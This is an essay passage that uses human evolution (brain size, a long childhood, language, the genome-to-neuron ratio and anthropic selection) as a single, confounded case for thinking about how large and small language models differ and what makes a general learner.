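Human evolution is a single case in which many things changed together. Human brains grew to about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and childhood became longer. Macaques at four months perform about as well as human infants at 12 months on one memory task, and some researchers think humans' slower development gives experience more influence on the brain. People also developed language and teaching, and later writing, which stores information outside the brain. Each change probably made the others more useful. For example, a long childhood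 is more useful with a large brain, and both are more useful in a culture with more to teach.

These changes happened together, as do the differences between large and small language models, but no one can go back and vary them separately. We can't tell from the human lineage alone how much of the difference came from extra synapses, how much from better attention and how much from what earlier generations passed down. A child raised without language or teaching would have nearly the same synaptic capacity as other children but would learn much less.

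The mouse genome is nearly as long as the human genome, but a mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Evolution has therefore increased the number of neurons more than a thousandfold without a comparable increase in genome length, much as Kirsch and colleagues enlarged a grid of LSTMs that shared one set of weights. This comparison is limited because the genomes also differ in content, and larger animals live longer and have larger bodies to control. The number of neurons also does not always predict learning. Elephants have about three times as many as people, mostly in a region that helps to control movement, and crows rival monkeys despite having far smaller brains.

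Humans show that a genome of about 6 billion bits is enough to produce a very general learner, given a cell to read it and an environment to develop in, and that a working memory of about four items doesn't rule this out. This single case can't show that a large synaptic state was necessary, or how often an outer optimiser would find such a learner if it started again. Only members of a lineage where the optimiser had succeeded could ask this question, so we would expect to find ourselves in one however rare success was.
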